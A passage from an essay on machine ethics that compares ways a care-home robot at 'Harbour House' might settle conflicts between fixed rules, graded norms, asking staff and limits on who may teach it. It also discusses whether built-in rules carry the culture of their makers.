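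| Graded norms | Works, because staying quiet costs little | Fails if many people's amusement outweighs one man's hurt | Works if a fall has enough weight |
| Asking a person | Works after one question | Depends on whom the robot asks | Works if someone is available |
| Limits on teaching | Works if residents may change how the robot greets them | Works if only Mr Novak may change what it calls him | Works, because Mrs Hale may not decide for her neighbour |

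Ranking the rules in a fixed order is the most predictable way to settle conflicts. Asimov's laws put avoiding harm to people first, obeying them second, and protecting the robot itself third. Fisher and colleagues point out that this doesn't help a machine choose between sparing one person a grave harm and sparing several people a lesser one, since both fall under the same law. A fixed order also leaves out why each rule exists. If engineers recorded that the robot announces itself to avoid startling people, it could turn on a soft light instead on Sunday evenings, when local custom calls for quiet.

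Graded norms are what Allen and colleagues call soft constraints, which a machine may stretch in pursuit of other goals. A robot could represent them with Malle and colleagues' scores for how strongly people demand each norm. But if it adds up the effects on everyone, many small pleasures can outweigh one person's hurt. Suppose 30 people each gain 0.05 points of enjoyment from the nickname, and Mr Novak loses 1 point. The total is 30 × 0.05 − 1, or +0.5, so the robot joins in. Doubling the weight on his hurt reverses the result at Harbour House, but in a home with more than 40 people who enjoy the joke, the robot would join in again. Sermanet and colleagues give a similar warning about constitutions that maximise overall benefit. A better rule would limit how much a custom may hurt any one person, however many others enjoy it.

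Asking avoids much of this guesswork, but the robot has to know when to ask and whom. ASIMOV-Agentic tests whether a model asks when it is uncertain, but a robot that has heard "Dribbles" a thousand times may not be uncertain. If it does ask, the staff may reply that everyone calls Mr Novak that, and he may laugh along if others are listening, so the robot should ask him in private. Questions also take up staff time. A robot that makes 200 choices a day and asks about 5 percent of them will interrupt someone ten times a day, unless it remembers the answers. While it waits for a reply, it should take the action that is easiest to undo and least likely to hurt anyone, which for the walking frame means leaving it within reach.

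It would be better to base limits on teaching the robot on who bears the consequences than on job titles, which might let a manager change more than a nurse and a nurse more than a resident. Olson's test shows the weakness of relying on rank alone, because permission from someone in authority doesn't make a cruel act acceptable. Each resident alone could decide what the robot calls them. Nurses would control care instructions, and no one on site could loosen the physical limits, much as the EU's machinery rules will require for hazardous settings.

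This arrangement is less helpful when people put themselves at risk. Railton imagines an elderly person who asks a machine not to report a worrying vital sign to the doctor. He wouldn't want the machine to simply adopt that preference, since it may not be in the person's interest. Misselhorn warns against the opposite mistake of reducing ethics to safety, because avoiding health risks at all costs can override a person's autonomy. A resident with dementia may be unable to say what he wants, and a relative who answers for him may answer badly. No ordering of rules resolves these cases, so before the robot arrives, the home should decide how the robot will handle them and tell the residents.

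For the three conflicts at Harbour House, a combination of methods works better than any single one. Limits that prevent serious injury should stay fixed. Protections for a person's dignity should override any custom, and only the person they protect should be able to relax them. Everything else that engineers build in, including the spoken greeting, should be a default that gives way to local custom.

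### Whose culture is built in?

Even a short list of fixed rules can reflect the culture of the people who wrote it. Fisher and colleagues warn that a manufacturer that builds in one moral code may impose one culture's morality on another. For example, a rule that the robot must get each person's consent may seem obvious to its makers but odd in a community where families make such decisions together.

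Olson considers a stronger version of the objection, that if a machine accepts its first principles only because engineers put them there, the engineers are playing God and have merely given their own opinions a higher status than other people's. He replies that the principles should be extremely abstract so that they depend less on any one society, but he takes the objection seriously and doesn't claim to have answered it. Abstract principles also give less guidance. A rule against demeaning people can apply almost anywhere because it doesn't specify whether using a first name is demeaning, so the robot still has to learn that from the people it serves.

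Railton's evidence offers some support for Olson's reply. Young children in a range of cultures resist rules they consider harmful or unfair, so a fixed rule against harm is unlikely to be just a local preference of its makers. The same evidence does not support a fixed rule about titles or greetings.

Sermanet and colleagues want communities to review a robot's constitution and change it to suit their own laws and culture. Editing the text is much easier than changing a model's weights. At Harbour House, however, the editors would include some of the people who call Mr Novak "Dribbles", so the limits on who may teach the robot should also apply to who may edit its rules.

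Leaving out written rules would not make the robot culturally neutral either. Jacniacki and Bilski found that language models can favour first names without being given a rule to do so. Mrs Patel's daughter can read a written rule that favours first names and ask the home to change it, but she can't find the same preference by reading a model's weights.
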